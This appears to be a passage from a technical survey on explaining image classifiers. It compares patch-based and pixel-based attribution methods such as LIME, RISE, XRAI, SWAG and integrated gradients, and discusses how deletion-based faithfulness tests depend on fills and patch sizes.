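In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer with dropped tokens showed almost none of the ResNet's bias towards predicting mazes and crosswords. It kept its original prediction for many photographs even with large areas removed, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so LIME's scores no longer depended on one. A transformer with blacked-out squares also did better than the ResNet, so part of the improvement came from the type of network, but dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

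Removing half of an image's tokens could still disrupt a model trained on complete images. To check, Jain and colleagues trained a second transformer with half of the tokens missing. It behaved much like the first, which suggests that the missing tokens did not disrupt the original model much. When Sridhar and colleagues compared remedies on medical data, MCal often left less bias than masking tokens in a vision transformer modified to accept attention masks. Token removal avoids the need to choose a fill, but users still need to test whether it works for their model and images.

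The method also requires access to the inside of the network, and it doesn't work for convolutional networks. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) acknowledges the second limitation in its own method, Token Insight. This method discards the most influential tokens one at a time until the prediction changes. In one example, this lowered the output for "polyp" to 0.44.

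Robust predictions can make single tokens look unimportant. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy barely changed after researchers masked up to half the tokens, starting with those with the least attention. If many tokens carry the same evidence, removing one has almost no effect, as with the patches of striped fur in the earlier example.

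### Are tokens good units for people?

A token matches a step in the model's computation, but its outline is unrelated to what the picture shows. At 16 pixels wide, it is too small to contain the dog's 20-pixel eye from the earlier grid example. A full explanation would also have 196 scores, one per token, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues showed people at most ten patches. After the first layer, each token also contains information from other squares, so it matches the computation only loosely.

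The program can also score patches larger than a token by dropping all the tokens that belong to each patch. A square 32 pixels wide, if it lines up with the grid, corresponds to exactly four tokens. Irregular patches fit the grid less well. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of it lies in the hidden patch, so removing the 400-pixel eye would delete at least four tokens, or 1,024 pixels. The score then includes the effect of removing some of the surroundings, as it does with widened in-painting.

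Jain and colleagues found that LIME's maps highlighted the main object more often for the transformer than for the ordinary ResNet, and so looked more sensible to people. They add that looking sensible does not guarantee a good explanation, since the model may rely on features that people would not choose.

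## Can an explanation combine patches with pixel scores?

A method can use different units at different stages. It can score single pixels and then add up the scores within each patch, which makes a pixel map easier to read. Or it can hide patches but still give every pixel its own score, which may recover detail that a single score per patch would miss.

### When LIME agrees with summed pixel scores

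Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and integrated gradients, which average a pixel's gradient between a baseline and the photograph. They first proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of altered copies grows. For patch $j$, the limit is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{c}\Bigl(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z'_k f]\Bigr)$$

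Here $f$ is the classifier's output on a random copy, $\pi$ is the copy's weight, $z'_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random copies. The constants $c$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of patches and the kernel width.

The proof assumes that the output is bounded, as a probability is, and that the surrogate has no ridge penalty. The classifier doesn't have to be smooth or even a neural network. With 60 patches and the default kernel width, the proof requires on the order of $10^{40}$ copies or more. This bound is far too pessimistic, since 1,000 copies came close to the predicted values in tests on handwritten digits.

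For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the limit becomes very simple:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar x_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $\bar x$ is the picture with every patch filled. Take a patch of three pixels with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With a black fill, it scores 0.45. With its own mean colour as the fill, it scores 0.09. If all the weights were equal, the mean colour would give a score of exactly 0, however large the weights were.

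Real classifiers are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them with a linear function whose weights are the classifier's gradients, averaged along the straight line between the photograph and the filled picture. Putting these weights into the formula gives the sum of the integrated gradients in the patch, with the filled picture as the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover this approximation, so they tested it by comparing the five highest-scored patches from each method.

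On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the overlap between the two lists was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest of four networks. On ordinary photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. An overlap of 0.43 means the lists share three of their five patches. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. Some of the disagreement probably comes from LIME's sampling error. The scores differed considerably even where the top patches matched.

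The resemblance disappears for classifiers that change in jumps. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero too, while LIME still works. Smoothness alone isn't enough either. Suppose a classifier's output is

$$f = 0.8\,h_1h_2h_3h_4 + 0.15\,h_5$$

where each $h$ runs from 0 for a hidden patch to 1 for a visible one. Integrated gradients give each of the first four patches 0.2 and the fifth 0.15. LIME with a wide kernel gives the first four 0.1 each and the fifth 0.15, which reverses the ranking. Summed pixel scores are therefore a good substitute for LIME only if the classifier is close to linear between the photograph and the filled picture.

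### XRAI: growing a region from pixel scores

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) built their method, *XRAI*, on summed integrated gradients after noticing that the scores of single pixels could be unreliable. In a simulation with two-pixel pictures, the output was 1 when both pixels had a value of 127 and below 0.5 at every other point of a coarse grid of values. Both pixels were equally important, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because the path from the baseline passed through values far from the picture being explained. The sum of the two scores was still correct.

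This is weaker support for patches than it seems. Integrated gradients guarantee the total only for the whole picture, and the two pixels were the whole picture. For a patch that covers part of a picture, Kapishnikov and colleagues had to rely on examples, such as a photograph of a cat and a dog. Positive and negative scores for the class "cat" were scattered over both animals, but they added up to a positive number in the box around the cat and a negative number in the box around the dog.

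XRAI works as follows:

1. The program divides the picture with Felzenszwalb's method at six different scales and drops patches of fewer than 20 pixels. Patches from different scales overlap.
2. It widens each patch by 5 pixels, so that the patch includes both sides of any edge along its border.
3. It computes integrated gradients twice, with a black and a white baseline, and combines them. With black alone, the dark body of a beetle scores almost nothing.
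4. It starts with an empty region and adds the patch with the highest total score per pixel, counting only pixels that the region doesn't yet contain.
5. It repeats this until the region covers the picture. Patches that joined earlier rank higher.

Suppose one patch covers a dog's head, with 2,000 pixels and a total score of 0.4, and a smaller patch inside it covers the nose, with 200 pixels and a total score of 0.1. The nose scores 0.0005 per pixel and the whole head 0.0002, so the method adds the nose first. The rest of the head then scores about 0.00017 per pixel, and the method adds it once no other remaining patch scores higher. Because the six segmentations overlap, the user doesn't have to choose a patch size in advance.

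To test XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues started with a blurred picture and sharpened the highest-ranked areas first. They plotted the classifier's output against the picture's compressed file size, a measure of its information content. For a ResNet-50, the area under this curve was 0.749 for XRAI, 0.575 for the same kind of integrated gradients without patches, and 0.760 for GradCAM. For Inception, it was 0.720 for XRAI and 0.703 for GradCAM. XRAI's advantage over GradCAM was much clearer in finding the outlines of objects, where XRAI scored 0.836 and GradCAM 0.742.

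The gain over plain integrated gradients is striking because grouping adds no new measurement of the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes XRAI as a layer on top of integrated gradients that makes them easier to read but leaves the underlying attribution unchanged. The test may also have contributed to the gain. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over area partly because they thought area penalised connected regions too heavily.

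### SWAG: averaging gradients within superpixels

A faster version of the same idea averages ordinary gradients. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019) reported that this could approximate LIME in a fraction of the time, for both photographs and video. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues developed the method further in *SWAG*, which computes gradients with Guided Backprop, takes the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels, and averages these values within about 300 SLIC superpixels.

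They also changed how SLIC draws the patches. In addition to colour and position, the distance between a pixel and a patch's centre can include the difference $d_g$ between their gradient scores:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

where $d_c$ and $d_s$ are the differences in colour and position, and each $w$ controls how much its term matters. A version without the colour term draws its boundaries only between areas of high and low gradient. It could separate a brown dog from brown grass if the network responded to one and not the other.

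The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds, except that the times are for ImageNet pictures. The retraining test removes the highest-scored pixels from all the pictures, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Deletion area | Area in the retraining test | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
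| Guided Backprop, single pixels | 0.046 | 0.231 | not reported |
| SWAG, patches from colour | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, patches from gradients | 0.057 | 0.179 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.074 | 0.210 | 4.76 |
| GradCAM | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.03 |
| XRAI | 0.063 | not tested | 30.57 |

Single pixels did best in the deletion test, both here and on the three other image collections, but did worse than every patch method in the retraining test. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the pixel map was too precise. If a program removes scattered pixels from a bird's head, the neighbouring pixels still show much the same thing, and a new network can learn to use them. Removing a whole patch leaves less to learn from. The original network is not retrained on the altered images, so scattered gaps can disrupt it badly.

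Drawing patches from gradients and then scoring them with the same gradients is somewhat circular, since any error in the gradients affects both steps. A test in which LIME scored the patches by removing them gives better evidence for them. Replacing 50 colour-based SLIC patches with gradient-based ones lowered LIME's deletion area on ImageNet from 0.126 to 0.099 for the ResNet-50.

Adding or averaging pixel scores always loses information, such as the contrast between a lesion's edge and its interior in the eye scans discussed earlier. SWAG ignores the signs of the scores so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, but the result then doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

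If the patches have names, a program can also combine their scores across pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) did this in a test with deliberately added watermarks. The average score per pixel was 0.0135 for "watermark", 0.0051 for "mane" and 0.0013 for "hooves". This made it obvious, without looking through the individual maps, that the classifier relied on the watermarks. Each average covers only the pictures in which the part appears. Counting a missing part as zero would favour parts that appear often.

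### RISE: hiding patches to score pixels

RISE, the method behind the map of the black sheep, goes in the other direction. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a score for every pixel without using gradients. Hiding pixels independently would have required far too many copies and might have triggered the adversarial effects described earlier, so they hid large, soft-edged areas instead:

1. The program fills a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, each with a probability of one half.
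2. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels and blends neighbouring cells, which gives a mask of values between 0 and 1.
3. It cuts a piece of 224 by 224 pixels from a random position in the mask, so the cells fall in a different place each time.
4. It multiplies the photograph by the mask, which darkens some areas gradually, and runs the classifier.

After $N$ masks, the score of pixel $p$ is

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

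where $M_i(p)$ is how visible the pixel is under mask $i$, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility, here 0.5, and $x \odot M_i$ is the masked picture. Suppose four masks give outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A pixel on the dog's nose has visibilities of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so its score is $(0.9 + 0.56 + 0.06 + 0)/2 = 0.76$. A pixel in the sky has visibilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its score is 0.5, the average output. In RISE, a pixel that makes no difference therefore scores about the average output and not zero.

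*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, without the soft edges, a pixel's RISE score is the average output when that pixel is visible. RISE is therefore closely related to LIME. In the three-patch dog example, the average output is 0.75 with the head visible, 0.55 with the body visible and 0.45 with the background visible. Subtracting the overall average of 0.45 and doubling the result gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which are LIME's scores with equal weights. With the same patches, equal weights and enough random copies, the two methods must rank the patches in the same order, though LIME's default weights can change that order.

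In the original experiments, RISE did better than LIME. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its insertion area was 0.727 to LIME's 0.694, and its deletion area was 0.108 to LIME's 0.122. But RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME used 1,000 copies, and their patches also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that pixel scores caused the improvement. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that some of RISE's maps were noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

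RISE is still a useful baseline because it works with any classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. If a method that uses a network's internals can't beat RISE, access to those internals hasn't made its explanations more faithful.

### Searching for the best mask

Another group of methods replaces random masks with a search for one good mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described two versions. The deletion version looks for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the prediction, and the preservation version for the smallest area that is enough to keep it. For deletion, the program looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

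$$\lambda \sum_p \bigl(1 - m(p)\bigr) + f(x_m)$$

where $m(p)$ is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a fully blurred one, $x_m$ is the altered picture, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for hiding a large area. The search follows the gradient for about 300 steps, so it needs access to the network.

With a separate value for every pixel, the search finds patterns that trick the model instead of explaining its output. In one photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it drew sharp shapes in the sky and left the object, a pole, untouched. Fong and Vedaldi therefore searched over a mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it to the size of the picture, penalised abrupt changes and shifted the picture slightly at each step. This mask is finer than RISE's but much coarser than the pixels. Units larger than a pixel are therefore necessary even when no one draws patches beforehand.

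Such a mask has the advantage that anyone can check it. In a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck's class from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the optimised mask lowered it sharply.

The result depends on $\lambda$, and there is no obvious way to weigh a larger area against a higher output. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area instead. Their program finds the best smooth mask that keeps 5% of the picture visible, then 10%, 20% and so on, and reports the smallest one that gives at least the original class score. In the test of whether a map's highest point falls on the right object, the method scored 88.0% and RISE 86.9% on one image collection with the older network VGG16. GradCAM did better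 than the method on a second collection with VGG16, and on both collections with ResNet-50.

The model gave a photograph of a porcupine a higher score when about 15% of the picture was kept and the rest blurred than when the whole picture was visible. Some of the blurred area must have counted against "porcupine". Among masks below the reported size, though, larger ones scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of the ImageNet pictures tested.

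In principle, no smaller smooth mask can match the reported one, but a gradient-based search may miss the best mask. The mask also marks each pixel as in or out, without ranking the pixels inside the region. Fong and colleagues had to add up the masks for several area sizes and blur the result to get a map with a highest point.

Deletion and preservation can highlight quite different regions. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion usually highlights fewer pixels, because it takes less to destroy the evidence for a class than to preserve enough of it. The reverse should hold when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, where either dog is enough, deletion has to remove both while preservation needs to keep only one.

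### Do finer maps contain new information?

RISE, LIME and the other removal methods differ in so many ways that comparing the complete methods doesn't show which part matters. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) instead compares more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, number of copies and scoring formula. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They took almost a billion classifier calls.

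The patches came from a 7 by 7 grid or from SLIC with 49 centres. Hidden patches faded towards the average colour of the training pictures, most strongly in the middle and less near the edges. Each combination then produced either one score per patch or one per pixel, calculated as

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

where $w_s$ is the score of patch $s$ and $M_s^p$ is how strongly pixel $p$ fades when the program hides that patch. If the head scores 0.6 and the background 0, a pixel that fades equally with both gets 0.3. One that fades nine times as strongly with the head gets 0.54.

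To compare the maps, Pihlgren and Främling removed the lowest-scored pixels first in one run, which resembles insertion in reverse, and the highest-scored pixels first in another, as in deletion. The table shows the classifier's average output in the first run minus its average output in the second, in percentage points. Higher is better, and each figure is an average over the networks, sampling methods and numbers of copies. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) here scores a patch by the average drop in output when the patch is hidden.

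| Units | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per patch | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per patch | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

For LIME, moving from grid patches to SLIC patches with pixel scores added 3.2 points. Within any row, the formulas differ by at most 1.3 points. This is expected given the link between RISE and LIME, since the formulas mostly rescale the same averages.

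The choice of copies mattered even more than the choice of units. With random sampling, LIME rose from 6.8 points with 50 copies to 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. The formula made a large difference under random sampling only when copies were scarce. With 50 copies, RISE and PDA still reached 16.0, while LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8. A linear surrogate for 49 patches has 50 numbers to estimate, including the constant, so with 50 copies there is no extra data to average out the noise. The formula also mattered when the program chose copies with as few or as many hidden patches as possible. With 400 such copies, PDA reached only 9.0 and SHAP 17.3.

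The pixel scores in this study cannot contain new information about the classifier, because they are weighted averages of patch scores, computed without extra classifier calls. Two photographs divided into the same patches, with the same patch scores, would get the same pixel map, whatever the patches showed. If a tag at the left edge of a patch decided the prediction, the formula would contain no information about the tag's position within the patch.

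Pixel scores may help because the fading hides the middle of a patch more than its edges, so the patch's score reflects the middle more than the edges. Important areas also tend to continue across patch borders, and the formula gives high scores to a border between two high-scored patches. The test itself may also favor pixel scores, because each step removes about 11% of the pixels, or roughly five and a half patches, and without pixel scores the program has to split the last patch arbitrarily. The improvement from pixel scores was smaller with SLIC (0.8 points for LIME, compared with 1.8 with the grid), perhaps because SLIC's borders already follow the picture.

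The original version of RISE adds some information because it shifts its masks at random. Pihlgren and Främling left the shifts out because most of the other formulas can't use them. With the shifts, the cells fall in a different place each time, so some masks hide a dog's eye but leave the cheek beside it visible, and the difference in output helps locate the eye. The map is still blurred, because each mask changes from fully hidden to fully visible over more than 30 pixels. RISE can therefore locate a small object more precisely than a fixed grid can, but it can't show which part of the object matters.

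One could test either kind of map directly by hiding the higher-scored half of a patch, then the lower-scored half, and comparing the drops in output. If the finer scores are informative, hiding the higher-scored half should usually cause the larger drop.

All three networks date from 2015 or earlier, and the study included no vision transformers or human participants. Pihlgren and Främling doubt whether a single automatic measure can compare maps that people would read so differently, such as large regions and smooth heat maps. Whether the measure is a good guide is a separate problem.

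### Returning whole superpixels

A pixel map can also be used to select the patches in an explanation. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) use one to choose a region that should be enough for the classifier to repeat its prediction. Keeping only the highest-scored pixels tends to produce a region full of holes, so one version of their method keeps or hides whole SLIC superpixels.

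The method is based on conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold from past examples so that it fails at a known rate:

1. An existing method, such as a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, scores every pixel in a set of calibration pictures.
2. For each picture, the program finds the highest threshold at which the remaining region still gives the original class. A superpixel remains if enough of its pixels reach the threshold, and everything else takes a baseline value.
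3. The program chooses one threshold low enough for the required share of the pictures. For 95% confidence with 99 calibration pictures, at least 94 must have a threshold of their own that is as high or higher.
4. For a new picture, it keeps every superpixel that passes the chosen threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures and is independent of them. A lower threshold reveals more of the picture, and the proof doesn't rule out that the extra area changes the prediction. For example, revealing a dog beside a cat could change the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

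Alkhatib and Lowry tested the method with ResNet-50 networks on six image collections. FastSHAP, the quick Shapley method, usually gave the smallest regions, and these are its results at 95% confidence.

| Pictures | Share of picture kept, superpixels | Share kept, single pixels | Same class, superpixels | Same class, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal | 24% | 30% | 93.0% | 86.9% |
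| Playing cards | 66% | 91% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Dogs and cats | 36% | 19% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 37% | 37% | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| Flowers | 95% | 99.6% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| Pets | 57% | 82% | 90.5% | 87.6% |

Superpixels kept a smaller share of the picture than single pixels did in five of the six collections, and they came closer to the promised 95% in most of them. They still fell clearly short for animals, flowers and pets. Single pixels reached 95% only for flowers, by keeping almost the whole picture. Scattered pixels on a blank background look less like a photograph than connected patches do, which may be why the networks recognised them less reliably.

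The size of the region matters. A region that covers 24% of an animal picture narrows down where the evidence is, while one that covers 95% of a flower picture explains almost nothing, even if the classifier repeats its prediction. A superpixel qualifies if it contains enough high-scored pixels (100 in the published code), whatever share of its area they make up. Large superpixels therefore qualify more easily, and a small part of one may bring up to the whole superpixel into the explanation.

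## Does a more readable explanation have to be less faithful?

Patches make an explanation easier to read by leaving out the detail inside each patch. If two classifiers differ only in that detail, no explanation based on those patches can show the difference.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

The earlier photograph of a dog on a lawn has four patches: head, body, grass and sky. Two invented classifiers recognise dogs by different features, A by the ears and B by the nose. Each gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if its feature is visible and 0.1 if it isn't.

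| Picture | Classifier A (ears) | Classifier B (nose) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole head hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the ears hidden | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only the nose hidden | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A program that hides whole patches can make only 16 copies of the photograph. In every copy the ears and the nose are both visible or both hidden, so the classifiers always agree:

$$f_A(h_x(z')) = f_B(h_x(z')) \quad \text{for every } z' \in \{0,1\}^4$$

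LIME, Shapley values and greedy search depend only on these outputs, so with the same random choices, each method gives the same result for both classifiers. The head has a Shapley value of 0.8, the other patches have values of 0, and a linear surrogate fits perfectly. Hiding the upper and lower halves of the head separately would reveal the difference with two extra calls, but drawing more copies or using a more flexible surrogate would not.

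The score of 0.8 is still correct for both classifiers, because hiding the head lowers the output by 0.8. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within some tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. The head's score meets the first condition when the changes hide whole patches. It misleads only if a reader concludes that the classifier uses the whole head.

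Few image classifiers meet the second condition, since most never see pictures with missing patches during training. The same paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition instead, because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of the larger changes that people have in mind.

Pixel scores can also be identical for models that behave differently. The plain gradient depends only on how a network responds very close to the photograph, and integrated gradients depend only on pictures along the line from the baseline to the photograph. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues give the example $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal all along the line, both score 0, as they would for a model that always outputs 0. Yet changing either one alone from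 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Would pixels explain the sepia classifier?

Patches failed in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Whether pixels do better depends on how the program displays them. If, for example, the "retro" score rises with the picture's average red value minus its average blue value, the gradient is slightly positive for every red value and equally negative for every blue value, which correctly describes the classifier.

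But programs usually combine the three colour values into one number per pixel. Adding them gives zero everywhere. Taking the largest absolute value gives the same positive number everywhere, so the map is a uniform block of colour. A reader could see that no region stands out, but couldn't tell that the tone matters.

Patch scores for this classifier depend on the colour used to fill hidden patches. If each hidden patch is filled with its own mean colour, the image keeps its sepia tone even when every patch is hidden, so all the scores are zero. With a grey fill, a patch's score depends on its size and how strongly it is tinted.

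The tone itself would be a more useful unit. The interpretable representation could include an entry that is 1 for the original colours and 0 for a black-and-white version. Running the classifier once on each version would then show how much the label depends on the tone. This only works if someone already suspects the tone, whereas the separate red and blue gradients could reveal it without a prior guess.

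### Three sources of error

A surrogate explanation can misdescribe a classifier in three ways. It can lose detail inside the patches, as with the ears and the nose. The surrogate may be too simple to describe how the patches interact. And if the program tests only a sample of the possible copies, its scores vary by chance.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished the sepia problem from poor fit. They warned that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even near the photograph, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and suggested using the measured fit to choose another type of surrogate. They expected LIME's weights to make it fairly robust to sampling noise, but *GLIME* later found that the weights were one cause of unstable explanations under some settings.

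Smaller patches reduce the loss of detail but can make the other two errors worse. In Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, the output is 1 if the whole shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans $p$ patches, an equal-weight linear fit to all copies has

$$R^2 = \frac{p}{2^p - 1}$$

The table also shows the sampling error with 1,000 random copies.

| Patches that share the shape | Score of each | $R^2$ | Standard error of each score |
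|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The surrogate describes the detector perfectly with one patch but describes almost nothing with ten, where the standard error is as large as the score. All ten patches are visible in only about one copy in 1,024.

This detector is an extreme case. If a classifier just added up the evidence from each pixel, a linear surrogate would fit equally well at any patch size, and smaller patches would only require more copies. Real classifiers fall between the two. In the document study, repeated runs agreed less as the grid around the text became finer.

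Gradient methods don't require fitting a surrogate or sampling copies of the image, but they measure the effect of changing pixels slightly instead of removing them. A finer map is therefore not necessarily more faithful.

### Faithful or merely plausible?

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect, and faithful if it reflects what the network used. If a classifier recognises a car by the road, as in the earlier example, highlighting the car is plausible but not faithful. People easily confuse the two because they can't see what the network used, only whether the highlighted area looks right.

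The same gap exists in language models. Attention weights seem to show which words a model relied on, but earlier work cited in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that they often did not match the basis of the model's decision.

Many evaluations include measures of plausibility. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 methods on nine measures. It requires a map to identify pixels that the classifier relies on, place its scores on the object instead of the background, and change when the user asks about a different class. The requirement to highlight the object penalises a faithful map whenever the classifier uses the background. One measure only checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies inside the object's outline.

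Patches drawn around whole objects have an advantage on such measures, because a high-scoring patch then covers the object exactly. But an implausible explanation can be more valuable, as with the printed codes that revealed the category of scanned documents. Someone who chose the most sensible-looking explanation might have missed those codes.

### Deleting pixels or patches

Deletion tests are meant to measure faithfulness without relying on human expectations. A test of this kind is needed because explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

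A test that removes pixels needs a rule for ties when it evaluates a patch map, because every pixel in a patch has the same score. Suppose the dog's head is a patch of 5,000 pixels and the test removes 1,000 at a time. If the test breaks ties from top to bottom, the ears disappear first and classifier A's output falls immediately, while classifier B's stays high until the test reaches the nose. If it breaks ties at random, both classifiers receive a head with missing pixels scattered across it. The same map can therefore get a different deletion area under each rule.

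Removing whole patches avoids ties. To test a pixel map this way, a program first averages its scores within each patch, as in a test described by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. This discards the detail the pixel map was supposed to add. A good pixel map would highlight the ears for A and the nose for B, but after averaging, the head would rank first in both maps. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) therefore evaluates both per-patch and per-pixel scores.

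Removing single pixels keeps the detail but produces speckled pictures unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also removed randomly chosen pixels in such a test for comparison. It concluded that the output drops partly because information is lost and partly because of the isolated gaps. A pixel map can therefore score well on this test because removing scattered pixels disrupts the network, much as adversarial noise does.

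The shape of the deletion curve can reveal adversarial effects. In a test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first but then stalled. The review attributes this to adversarial effects, which hiding patches and LRP did not trigger. Which method wins can therefore depend on when the test stops. Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing 15% of the pixels to keep the pictures closer to real photographs.

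Cai and colleagues also cite the problem that a program can search directly for the order of removal that lowers the output most. That order would score best on the deletion test without describing how the classifier handles the original picture.

Deletion and insertion also ignore the size of the scores. A map that gives the head 0.60 and the body 0.20 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.41 and 0.40. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a measure that also compares the size of the scores with the model's response.

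Another test that uses the size of the scores removes random sets of units and checks whether their total score matches the drop in the model's output. Gevaert and colleagues found that, on large pictures, this test gave a clearer signal with patches than with single pixels. Across eight image collections, however, different measures seemed to capture different properties, and a method's results on one collection did not reliably predict its results on another.

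### Forty versions of one test

The results of deletion tests also depend heavily on the fill. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that different pixel-removal tests rank methods in conflicting orders. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the size of this conflict using 40 versions of the test, one for each combination of five fills, four patch counts from 25 to 5,000, and two versions of ResNet-50. They used each version of the test to rank several pixel-scoring methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

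The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the program removed the highest-scored patches first, and 23 when it removed the lowest-scored patches first. In one comparison of three methods that removed the highest-scored patches first, integrated gradients ranked first when the gaps were filled from other training pictures and last when a diffusion model filled them. Blücher and colleagues warn that a researcher could make almost any method look best by choosing a suitable version.

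Fills differ in how recognisable they leave the picture, which is part of the problem. Suppose that removing patches in random order gives an average output of 0.7. With a perfect explanation, removing the important patches first could lower this average by up to 0.7, but removing them last could raise it by only 0.3. With a harsher fill that gives a random average of 0.2, the limits are a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.8. Each order of removal separates good methods from bad ones only if there is enough room for their results to differ.

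Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{lowest first}} - \text{area}_{\text{highest first}}$$

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) equals the familiar insertion area minus deletion area when both tests use the same fill. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 whatever the fill. With SRG, the 40 versions produced only seven different rankings of the methods, which disagreed only about the lower-ranked ones. This agreement makes the result harder to manipulate, but all the versions could still share the same bias.

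The effect of patch size also depends on what replaces the removed patches. With constant colours or content from other pictures, the classifier stayed more confident when a few large patches were replaced than when many small ones were. In-painting worked better with small patches, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Using the same fill for patches and near-pixel units therefore doesn't make the comparison between them neutral.

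Blücher and colleagues then used SRG to compare methods that score patches with methods that score pixels, on pictures divided into 25 patches.

| Method | Units scored | SRG (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, gaps filled from surrounding pixels | Patches | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, constant average colour | Patches | 0.40 |
| LRP | Pixels | 0.35 |
| Removing one patch at a time | Patches | 0.33 |
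| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | Pixels | 0.30 |
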